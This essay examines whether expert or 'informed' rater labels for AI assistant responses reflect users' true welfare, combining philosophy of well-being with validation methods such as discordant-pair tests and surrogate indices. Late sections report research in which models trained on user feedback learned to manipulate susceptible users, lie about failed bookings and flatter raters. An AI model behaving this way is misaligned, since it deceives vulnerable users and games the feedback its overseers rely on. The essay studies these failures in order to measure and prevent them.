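In modern economics, "utility" is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility and contrast it with experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally likely to use either one. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

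The basic quantity in their theory is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. To get from moments to a whole episode, they assume that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better. They prove that the total must then be a sum over time:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

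Here u(t) is the feeling at time t, and v rescales it so that a better feeling never scores lower than a worse one and neutral stays at zero. Early and late minutes count equally.

Suppose the widower spends seven hours a week with the flattering chatbot, which feel like +3 each, and another four watching television at +1. His total is 21 + 4 = 25. Seven hours with the candid chatbot feel like only +1 each, but it persuades him to spend the four television hours in a choir instead. If he enjoys the choir at +4 an hour, his total is 7 + 16 = 23, and the flattering chatbot is better for him. If he enjoys it at +5, his total is 7 + 20 = 27, and the candid one is better. On this theory, the choice between the chatbots depends on how the rest of his week feels, which his rating of the chat doesn't measure.

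Ratings given afterwards aren't a good substitute, because of the peak-end rule. Kahneman and colleagues describe a medical counterpart to the cold-water experiment, a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for an extra, mildly uncomfortable minute, which improved their later ratings. A researcher who thinks feelings are what matter should therefore prompt users to report their mood at intervals in the weeks after the advice. If only a later survey is possible, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average.

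They don't claim that only feelings matter. Their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant standard, so for their own measure they accept something very close to step 4.

### What a better-informed person would want

People sometimes want things because they have the facts wrong, so wanting something doesn't make it good for them. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, and for Railton that makes them good for Lonnie.

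Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not for himself, because being better informed changes what he wants for himself too. Lonnie badly needs more information, for example, while Lonnie-Plus has no use for it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an informed self who has learned to love fine wine. He may want an expensive bottle for himself but not for his actual self, who would hardly taste the difference. Raters can easily overlook this adjustment, as when an expert asks "Which response would I find more useful?" instead of which would be more useful to the user.

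An informed-rater label is a rough attempt to consult someone like Lonnie-Plus, because the rater is a different person and has only some of the facts. But Railton's theory explains how such a label could be closer to the truth. According to Railton, fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. Lonnie-Plus's wish reveals those facts but doesn't create them.

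Railton's view also suggests an answer to an objection from the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of the literature. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if wanting something made it good for a person, it would be hard to explain why their wants should count for more once they are informed.

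For the patient, this theory gives the same result as the answer key. He wants relief from a headache, and if he knew that twelve tablets could damage his liver, he would want himself to stop at eight. The engineer's case is harder because she also needs to know what living each life would be like.

### Whether anyone could be informed enough

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is "unworkable". A written description of twenty years at the water company would leave out much of what they are like, so the ideal adviser apparently has to experience them, along with every other life the engineer could lead. Sobel doubts that one mind could hold all these experiences.

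If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. She can't experience the water company as someone who has never known anything else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict in each, and she then needs a further rule for combining them.

Sobel has since become less pessimistic. According to Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, Sobel suggests that comparing possible futures two at a time might be enough. Bramble doubts that such comparisons could produce a reasonably detailed ranking of lives. Sobel's suggestion is attractive for labels, since a label usually compares only two responses. But an objection by the philosopher Connie Rosati applies even to comparisons between two lives.

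Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the objection by contrasting two kinds of choice. Someone who chooses liquorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes they had before, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would need to change character so readily that she had no settled character from which to prefer one of them. Likewise, ten years at the start-up might make the engineer find a secure job stifling, and ten years at the water company might make her unable to see why anyone would give up their evenings. It isn't clear who should compare the two careers.

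Rosati also argues that a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless man hurts his friends, but if the man has none, advice based on it may not move him. In Shemmer's related example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and the actual person has no obvious reason to follow.

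The attempt to correct a judgement can change the person who makes it, which is a different problem from an assistant's advice changing its user. Railton warns in a footnote that informing someone may alter the interests we hoped to measure. Suppose a researcher shows the engineer a vivid simulation in which the start-up collapses and she loses her house. If she now prefers to stay, she may have learned something about the odds or become more frightened of risk, and the label would look the same in both cases.

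These objections are stronger when the person has more to learn. The patient needs only one number, and learning it doesn't change his character. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to theories that require complete information. Under a more modest theory, the engineer's interests might be what she would want when she is calm and has the facts she can take in. This is much closer to something a developer could test, but it may also allow more than one answer, since two calm engineers with the same facts can make different choices.

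The widower already knows the fact that seemed most likely to change his mind, so on a modest theory the flattering chatbot is probably good for him. Rosati, however, argues that people's ideals about what sort of person to be may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among their motives. A researcher should therefore count the widower's wish to be a man who didn't need admiration, if he has one. Otherwise, a theory based on his desires provides little reason to overrule him.

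### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

According to the third kind of theory, often called an objective list theory, some things are good for a person whatever they feel or want. These typically include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. If honest company is on the list, the widower loses something every evening, no matter how much he enjoys himself or how well he understands the chatbot.

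In *Behavioral welfare economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers people whose chosen ends make their lives go worse, for instance because they die early and get too little in return. The cause is sometimes missing information or a bias, but he argues that the real problem may sometimes be a philosophical one about what it means to have a good life. In that case, more facts might not change the person's mind, so an informed-rater label that contradicts their view needs a justification other than the rater's knowledge.

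Somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts. The engineer's case shows how much discretion that person has, since financial security and achievement could both be on the list. Railton prefers not to use a list to rule out unattractive ends. He thinks some people may be made so that they need things the rest of us find unappealing, and that denying this would be wishful thinking. He can still call a cruel desire immoral without claiming that satisfying it is bad for the person who has it.

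Step 2 therefore matters in practice for the widower, but much less for the patient. Twelve tablets could cause suffering, defeat the patient's own purpose and damage his health, so the response with eight as the answer is better whichever theory is right.

### What the five criteria measure

Step 3 claims that each criterion fits some of the theories better than others.

| Criterion | If good means feeling good | If good means getting what one would want when informed | If some things are good regardless |
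|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | Matter through their effect on feelings | Matter if the user needs the fact to reach an aim | Matter directly if knowledge is on the list |
| Payoffs set by an experimenter | Matter if higher payoffs feel better | Stand in for the participant's wants | Matter if the payoff reflects a listed good |
| Agreement among experts | Useful if experts can forecast feelings | Useful if experts know the user's aims | Useful if experts have the right list |
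| Outcomes such as health or company | Causes of good and bad feelings | Matter if the user would want them | Direct measures of listed goods |
| Later satisfaction and regret | A distorted memory of feelings | Evidence of what the user wants, if they now understand what happened | Weak evidence |

The criteria do differ, but each can still be useful to someone who holds another theory. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same condition who wants clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton doesn't define a person's good as feeling better, but he expects people whose wants match their interests to feel better on the whole. A researcher who accepts his theory can therefore use mood and health as evidence about a person's interests. Step 3 is true of what each criterion measures directly, but the criteria overlap more in what they indicate.

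Life satisfaction is the easiest criterion to misread, because the survey question "How satisfied are you with your life?" looks like a measure of happiness. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) argues that the idea behind it is a kind of desire theory, because the answer is a judgement about one's life and not a feeling. One of the paper's two serious objections to the life satisfaction theory is that people could make their lives go well or badly at any time, for any reason, by judging them differently. For example, the engineer could make her life go well by deciding that owning a good bicycle was enough. If her satisfaction were what mattered, an assistant could serve her as well by praising the bicycle as by helping her choose a job.

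Step 4 also needs a qualification. A researcher who scores the two paracetamol responses against an answer key only has to assume that the patient wants relief without harming himself. The theories agree in this case, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. They will generally agree whenever the user's aim is harmless and a response contains a plain factual error about how to achieve it.

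If one response tells the engineer that the start-up has enough money for two years when it has enough for four months, that response is defective under any of the theories. This verdict is about what tends to happen, since some people do thrive after acting on a falsehood. Correcting the error still leaves her a choice between two kinds of life, which the theories may rank differently. The widower has no error left to correct. If informed raters prefer the candid chatbot for him, someone who thinks honest company is good in itself may call their label bias-corrected, while someone who thinks his informed wishes determine his interests may call it a new bias.

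### Whether there is a true preference to find

The error model behind "bias-corrected" contains a true value, v, which bias and noise obscure. Behavioural economists often treat people's choices similarly, regarding inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they find implausible as both psychology and philosophy.

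Suppose the engineer leans towards the start-up when a conversation begins with what she might build there, and towards the water company when it begins with her mortgage. Neither leaning rests on a mistake about the facts, so correcting her mistakes won't reveal which job she truly prefers. If nothing else settles the matter, there is no single v for her, and it makes no sense to ask which of two labels is closer to it.

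Some economists try to do without the inner agent. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) had already proposed a rule based only on choices. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule never overrules what people choose, and under weak assumptions it never ranks options in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. But it often gives no ranking. The engineer chooses each job under some description, so the rule ranks neither job above the other.

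The rule becomes more informative if the researcher first discards choices that people made while demonstrably misunderstanding their options. Bernheim (2016) defends a framework of this kind in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Suppose the engineer picks the water company under every description except one, and that time she thought the start-up had enough money for two years. The researcher can confirm the mistake by asking her how much money the start-up has. With that choice removed, the water company is better for her by the rule, and the researcher hasn't had to assume that she has perfectly consistent preferences underlying her actual choices. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used similar reasoning in their experiment with compound interest, where they trusted a choice made from a plain description of a payment more than one made from a confusing description.

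Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification in another way, by distinguishing procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). We can ask what would make the engineer's attitudes coherent without supposing that she has an inner agent whose attitudes were coherent all along. But she could become coherent by settling on either job, so a rater can't use coherence alone to decide which response to prefer.

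Discarding demonstrable mistakes is probably the most useful of these ideas for labels, because it gives "bias-corrected" a meaning that a researcher can check. An informed-rater label corrects an ordinary one if the ordinary rater misunderstood something identifiable and people who understand it choose differently. If nobody can identify a misunderstanding, the researcher should leave open whether the label is a correction. Some cases will still be disputed. If the engineer knows that start-up employees work long hours but fails to imagine how tired she will be, it is hard to say whether she has misunderstood her options, and no further fact would settle it.

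The widower's case is clearer. His daughter has corrected his misunderstanding, and he still makes the same choice, so the rule favours the flattering chatbot, though that result may be unwelcome.

### Whose values the rater applies

Informed raters may replace the user's values with their own. This worry is more specific than the worry that experts have different tastes from other people, because it concerns how raters judge for someone else. Shemmer points out that when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. A rater who wants the engineer to be brave may likewise be expressing the rater's own goals. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire theories, that we should not judge how well a person's life goes by ends that are completely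 alien to them.

One solution is to tell raters what the user is trying to achieve. This adds almost nothing in the patient's case, since nearly everyone who asks about a safe dose wants the same thing, but it could help a great deal in the engineer's. She might say that she has two small children, wants to keep her house and has always regretted not building something of her own. A rater who knows this doesn't have to guess her aims, but still has to decide how much the house matters compared with the regret, and may well judge that by their own priorities instead of hers.

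A developer can reduce this problem by asking users what trade-off they would accept. Suppose the engineer says she would join the start-up if the chance of its folding within a year were below 40%. A specialist who has studied similar companies puts the chance at 60%, so the response that favours staying fits her aims better. The engineer has already decided how much risk she would accept, so the specialist only has to estimate the risk. If the estimate is wrong, that is a factual error, which the record of similar companies could reveal.

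A researcher can also check whether raters use the aims they receive. She tells one group that the engineer cares most about security and another that the engineer cares most about building something new, and keeps the rest of the instructions the same. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second prefer the response that favours staying, changing the aim has moved the labels by only 5 percentage points. The start-up may be such a bad prospect that it would disappoint the engineer either way. But if the researcher chose a pair of responses for which the aim should matter, the raters are more likely applying their own attitude to risk.

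Telling raters to "choose whatever is best for the user" doesn't solve the problem. Shemmer considers a similar repair to Railton's theory, in which the informed self must be benevolent, and finds it circular because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Each rater would have to supply their own definition of "best". One might count the widower's pleasant evenings while another counted the friends he isn't making, and their disagreement would look like noise even though each was answering consistently.

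Shemmer's own minimum requirement is that someone the person reasonably trusts could see the justification for the advice. A developer could adapt this by having raters write down their reasons and asking such a person to read them. This check would expose a rater who prefers the start-up only because they admire risk-takers. It wouldn't settle the widower's case, because he trusts his daughter, and she already agrees with the raters who want him to have a more candid companion.

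If raters are told that the widower wants to feel admired in the evenings, those who accept that aim will prefer the flattering response, and their label will match the ordinary one. Raters who still prefer the candid response must believe that honest company is good for him whether or not he wants it. They may be right, but they can't point to any fact about the chatbot that he has missed, whereas the pharmacists in the aspirin study knew something about the tablets that other shoppers didn't.

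## Combining imperfect criteria in one test

Every criterion for checking labels has flaws, but a researcher can still learn a good deal from one by applying it to the right pairs of responses and working out how its flaws could change the result.

### The discordant-pair test

The right pairs to test are the discordant ones, where ordinary and informed raters rank the two responses in opposite order. If both groups prefer response A, their labels are either both right or both wrong, so the pair can't show whether informing the raters helped.

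Suppose ordinary and informed raters label the same 1,000 pairs of responses and disagree on 200. For each of these 200 pairs, the researcher randomly gives some users one response and some the other, and asks them two weeks later whether their problem is solved. By this criterion, the better response is the one whose users more often say yes. It is the informed raters' choice in 130 pairs (65%) and the ordinary raters' choice in the other 70.

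If informing the raters had made no difference, we would expect about 100 agreements, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The result is about 4 standard errors above 100, so chance is a poor explanation.

The informed raters' accuracy isn't 65%, though, because the criterion makes mistakes too. It agrees with them when both are right and when both are wrong. If q is the share of discordant pairs on which the informed label is right, c is the criterion's accuracy, and the criterion's mistakes have nothing to do with which label is right, then:

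share of agreements = c × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q)

If the criterion is right 80% of the time, 0.65 = 0.2 + 0.6q, so q is 75%. With only 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 86%.

The informed label is therefore right on about 150 of the discordant pairs and the ordinary label on about 50, so the informed label is 10 percentage points more accurate over all 1,000 pairs. The test provides no information about the other 800 pairs, but the difference is the same however often both groups were wrong on them.

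The estimate depends heavily on the criterion's accuracy:

| Accuracy of the criterion | Estimated share of discordant pairs on which the informed label is right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 88% |

An accuracy of 60% would imply a share of 125%, which is impossible. If other evidence suggested that the criterion was only 60% accurate, the researcher should suspect that its mistakes are related to the labels.

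### When the criterion and the label share errors

Suppose informing the raters did not improve their labels, so the informed label is right on 100 of the 200 discordant pairs. The criterion is still right on 80% of the pairs, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the informed raters. It is right on 95 of the 100 pairs where they are right and on 65 of the 100 where they are wrong. It then agrees with them on 130 pairs, the same number as before: 95 where both are right and 35 where both are wrong.

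The researcher can work out how far shared errors could distort the estimate. A criterion with 80% accuracy is wrong on 40 of the 200 pairs. If all 40 mistakes are among the 130 agreements, the informed label is right on only 90 pairs (45%). If all 40 are among the 70 disagreements, it is right on 170 (85%). To justify the 75% estimate, the researcher therefore needs an argument that the errors are independent. Collecting more pairs won't show this, because agreement looks the same whether it comes from knowledge or from a shared error, as with the experts who shared a mistaken belief.

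### Measures that should agree and measures that should not

One way to look for shared errors is to compare measures that use very different methods. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of the trait it is supposed to measure and the method it uses. Two scores can agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same method.

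Their examples include a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. But their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 therefore probably reflects the way children rate each other more than it reflects either trait, though someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

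Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of other traits, even when those measures use the same method. To apply this to labels, a researcher could have experts rate responses for benefit to the user and, separately, for polish, then measure both qualities in another way. The results might look like this:

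| Measure | Correlation with experts' ratings of benefit |
|---|---|
| Users' success two weeks later | 0.30 |
| Experts' ratings of polish | 0.65 |
| A program's score for length and formatting | 0.35 |

The correlation of 0.30 is convergent evidence, but the experts' ratings of benefit are more closely related to polish, even when a program measures the polish. The experts may be rewarding good presentation, or useful responses may tend to be well written. To find out which, the researcher could have someone rewrite the responses so that each pair is equally polished, then ask new experts to rate them.

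The reasoning works only if the methods don't share errors. Campbell and Fiske regard the independence of methods as a matter of degree. They think researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that two measures agree more than their shared method would explain.

AI judges make shared methods a common problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, ranked 53 models. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two that both used an AI judge tended to give similar rankings. Once the paper accounted for this, benchmarks meant to measure the same concept were no more alike than others. If one AI judge simulates the consequences for the informed raters and another scores the criterion, their agreement may come from shared tendencies.

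Some researchers take precautions against this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion and does not let AI judges rate models from their own provider. But many researchers look only for convergent evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews 50 tasks in which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers reported some check of validity for 42 of the tasks. They checked for convergent evidence in 38, and reported only one kind of check in 28.

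### Estimating error rates without a key

The 80% accuracy in the discordant-pair test also has to be estimated. Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is itself imperfect. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of both tests without knowing who is ill, by using them in two populations with different rates of disease.

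Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in an American school district and a sanatorium:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

One population doesn't provide enough data to estimate all five unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease. The four rows of results provide only three independent proportions, because they must add up to 100%. A second population provides three more and, if the tests work equally well there, adds only one unknown, its own rate of disease. That makes six equations with six unknowns.

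Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school population and 71.7% of the sanatorium population had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of those who had it and the Tine test missed 3.1%. In a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%, so the method's estimates were close even though it worked without knowing who had the disease.

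For labels, the "disease" could be the informed label being right about a discordant pair, and the two "tests" could be two criteria, such as users' success and the choices of people who read a plain description of the consequences. The researcher also needs two sets of discordant pairs in which the informed label is right at different rates. One set could come from raters who received relevant facts, and the other from raters who received equally long but irrelevant ones. The calculation gives the share of pairs in each set on which the informed label is right. It also allows for a criterion being biased towards the informed raters, because it estimates separately how often the criterion agrees with them when they are right and when they are wrong.

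The method needs three assumptions:

- The two criteria make their mistakes independently of each other. If they always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the calculation would put both error rates at zero.
- Each criterion has the same error rates in both sets. This could fail here, because raters with irrelevant facts may disagree with ordinary raters mainly on close calls, which are harder for the criteria too.
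- Each criterion does better than chance. Otherwise the equations have a second solution, with right and wrong exchanged.

With six equations and six unknowns, no information is left over to test the assumptions. A third criterion would give 14 equations and only 8 unknowns. If no set of error rates then fitted the data well, at least one assumption would be wrong. A good fit would be reassuring but not conclusive, because all three criteria could still share some errors.

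### A rare signal that leaves little doubt

Some user actions are rare but very informative. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used one to estimate which notifications people valued on Twitter. They assumed that anyone who clicked "See less often" on a notification did not value it. They treated this click as an anchor, a signal whose meaning is assumed to be known, and used it to infer what other behaviour implied.

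Product returns could be an anchor for shopping advice. Suppose 20% of an assistant's recommendations are bad, and 2% of all its recommendations end with the customer returning the product because it lacks a feature the assistant promised. If only bad recommendations end this way, one bad recommendation in ten does. The researcher can then estimate how many bad recommendations each group of raters approved:

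| Recommendations approved by | Returned | Estimated share that were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 1.5% | 15% |
| Informed raters | 0.5% | 5% |

The researcher has to guess the 20%, but whatever the true figure is, the ordinary raters approved bad recommendations at three times the rate.

The comparison assumes that customers are equally likely to return a bad product whichever raters approved the recommendation. But a response charming enough to win ordinary raters' approval may also make customers less likely to return the product. If customers returned the product after only one in twenty of the bad recommendations that ordinary raters approved, then 30% of those raters' approved recommendations were bad, and the test understates the informed raters' advantage.

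Milli and colleagues' own model requires three assumptions about the anchor. It must give information about value that the user's other behaviour doesn't, it must not cause any of that other behaviour, and it must mean the same thing whatever the user did beforehand.

The researchers' results also depended on how they assumed the behaviours were connected. They started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. In an early version of the model, a click lowered that chance to 32%, because the model left out the fact that people often opened a notification before deciding they wanted fewer like it. After the researchers added this connection, a click raised the chance to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%. They noticed the problem because the first result was implausible, but an equally large mistake in a study of advice might look reasonable.

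Positive signals are often harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" button as an anchor because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. A thumbs-up for an AI response may likewise mean only "thanks, that's enough".

### Early results in place of late ones

Some consequences take years to appear, so researchers look for a surrogate, an early measure that can stand in for the late outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that the surrogate predict the late outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that among patients with the same early results, the late outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they received. A correlation between the two measures isn't enough to meet this requirement.

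Whether a measure qualifies depends on which treatments the researcher is comparing. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparing drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not in comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because those can protect the heart in another way.

An informed-rater label is a kind of surrogate, since developers use it in place of the user's later welfare. In the AI Consult trial, physicians' ratings improved without a clear gain for patients. The ratings may have failed as a surrogate, but the trial was too small to tell.

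*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. Suppose a developer has trained one assistant on ordinary labels and another on informed-rater labels, and wants to know which gives better career advice.

1. The developer studies records of past job-seekers. In these, each extra application in the first month predicts a 2-point higher chance of having a job a year later, and each extra interview predicts a further 5 points.
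2. The developer randomly assigns new users to the two assistants. Users of the informed-label assistant send one more application on average and get 0.4 more interviews.
3. Multiplying and adding gives a predicted gain of 1 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 percentage points in employment.

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions that are harder to defend. The assistants must affect employment only through applications and interviews, and applications and interviews must predict employment for the new users as they did for past users. Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold, because nobody in them has both an assigned assistant and a known later employment outcome.

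An assistant can easily break the link. Suppose it writes the applications itself, and each user sends five extra generic applications. The index predicts a 10-point gain from the applications alone, even if employers throw them away. Athey and colleagues give the similar example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

Motivation can also mislead the developer. Motivated people send more applications and are more likely to find work for other reasons, so past records exaggerate the benefit of each application. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes can make a surrogate overestimate the long-term effect. A website change can even increase visitors' activity at first but eventually cause more of them to leave.

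The method has worked in at least one demanding test. Athey and colleagues used it on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Data on employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the long-term effect closely.

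Online companies have more experience with short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from companies and universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week results led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time.

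The exceptions are relevant to AI advice because several involve the quality of content. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Even the late outcomes in such experiments mostly measure whether people keep using the service, which is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. The experts concluded that nothing fully replaces a long experiment, but that even a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate works. A developer who relies on early signs should therefore follow some users long enough to see the outcome that matters.

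### Checking again after training

Wen and colleagues' raters became less accurate after the model trained on human approval, so labels that passed every test before training can fail afterwards. Suppose informed raters judge 95% of ordinary responses correctly but only 10% of one unusual kind, such as confident reassurance backed by invented research. If 1% of responses are of this kind, overall accuracy is 94%. Raters approve of these responses, so training makes them more common. Once they make up 30% of responses, overall accuracy falls to 70%, even though the raters judge each kind of response as well as before.

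A developer should therefore repeat the discordant-pair test with responses from the trained model. Comparing the new model with the old one on the same requests also helps. If informed raters prefer the new model's response 70% of the time but users do better with it only 52% of the time, the model has probably learned to please the raters more than to help users. The developer has to keep the criterion out of training, because otherwise the model may learn to exploit the criterion's errors too.

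An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and ticket booking. Even when only 2% of users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

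Williams and Carroll also tried correcting the feedback by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it tried to talk customers out of travelling instead, which the filter did not flag as harmful. Correcting a label for one known error may not stop the model from exploiting another.

The users were simulated and the models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any assistant. If a label is right 90% of the time for 98% of users and 10% of the time for the other 2%, its average accuracy is about 88%. A random sample of 200 users would include only about four from the smaller group, so developers need to recruit many more people who are likely to be vulnerable, such as those in distress or with firmly held false beliefs, and report results for them separately.

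Separate results for each group of users aren't enough either. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting when the model can see which users are susceptible. But the model usually can't tell who is hoping for validation, and then it becomes more willing to endorse everyone's conduct. Comparing the model with its version from before the training could detect this change, which a comparison between groups of users could miss because they all receive worse advice.

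### Matching criteria to requests

An overall result can also combine success on one kind of request with failure on another. The 130 agreements in the discordant-pair test might be 80 out of 100 on factual questions and 50 out of 100 on personal ones. That would be strong evidence for the informed label on factual questions but no evidence for it on personal ones. Each kind of request therefore needs enough discordant pairs of its own and a suitable criterion.

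Moral requests are the hardest to test. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to report her brother for benefit fraud. A researcher can check what the assistant says about the law and ask her a year later whether she regrets her decision. But the right decision also depends on what she owes to her brother and to other people, and it might leave her worse off, so even a perfect measure of her own interests would not show which response gave the better moral advice.

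| Kind of request | Evidence that could count against the informed-rater label | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Informed raters do no better than ordinary raters against an answer key they haven't seen | They approve fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones, and users reach the right conclusion |
| Purchase | They approve dominated options, or advice that leads to more returns | Their labels match what buyers choose after reading a plain description of each option |
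| Medical | They miss factual errors, or patients do worse with the responses they prefer | Patients do better with those responses in a large enough randomised trial, on outcomes the patients care about |
| Personal | Their labels stay the same when the user's aims change, in cases where the aims should matter | Randomly assigned users make more progress towards aims they stated beforehand, and still endorse the advice after learning about the alternatives |
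| Moral | They rely on false claims about the facts or the law, or change their labels when only the wording changes | Accuracy on the factual parts; agreement among people with different moral views is weak support for the rest |
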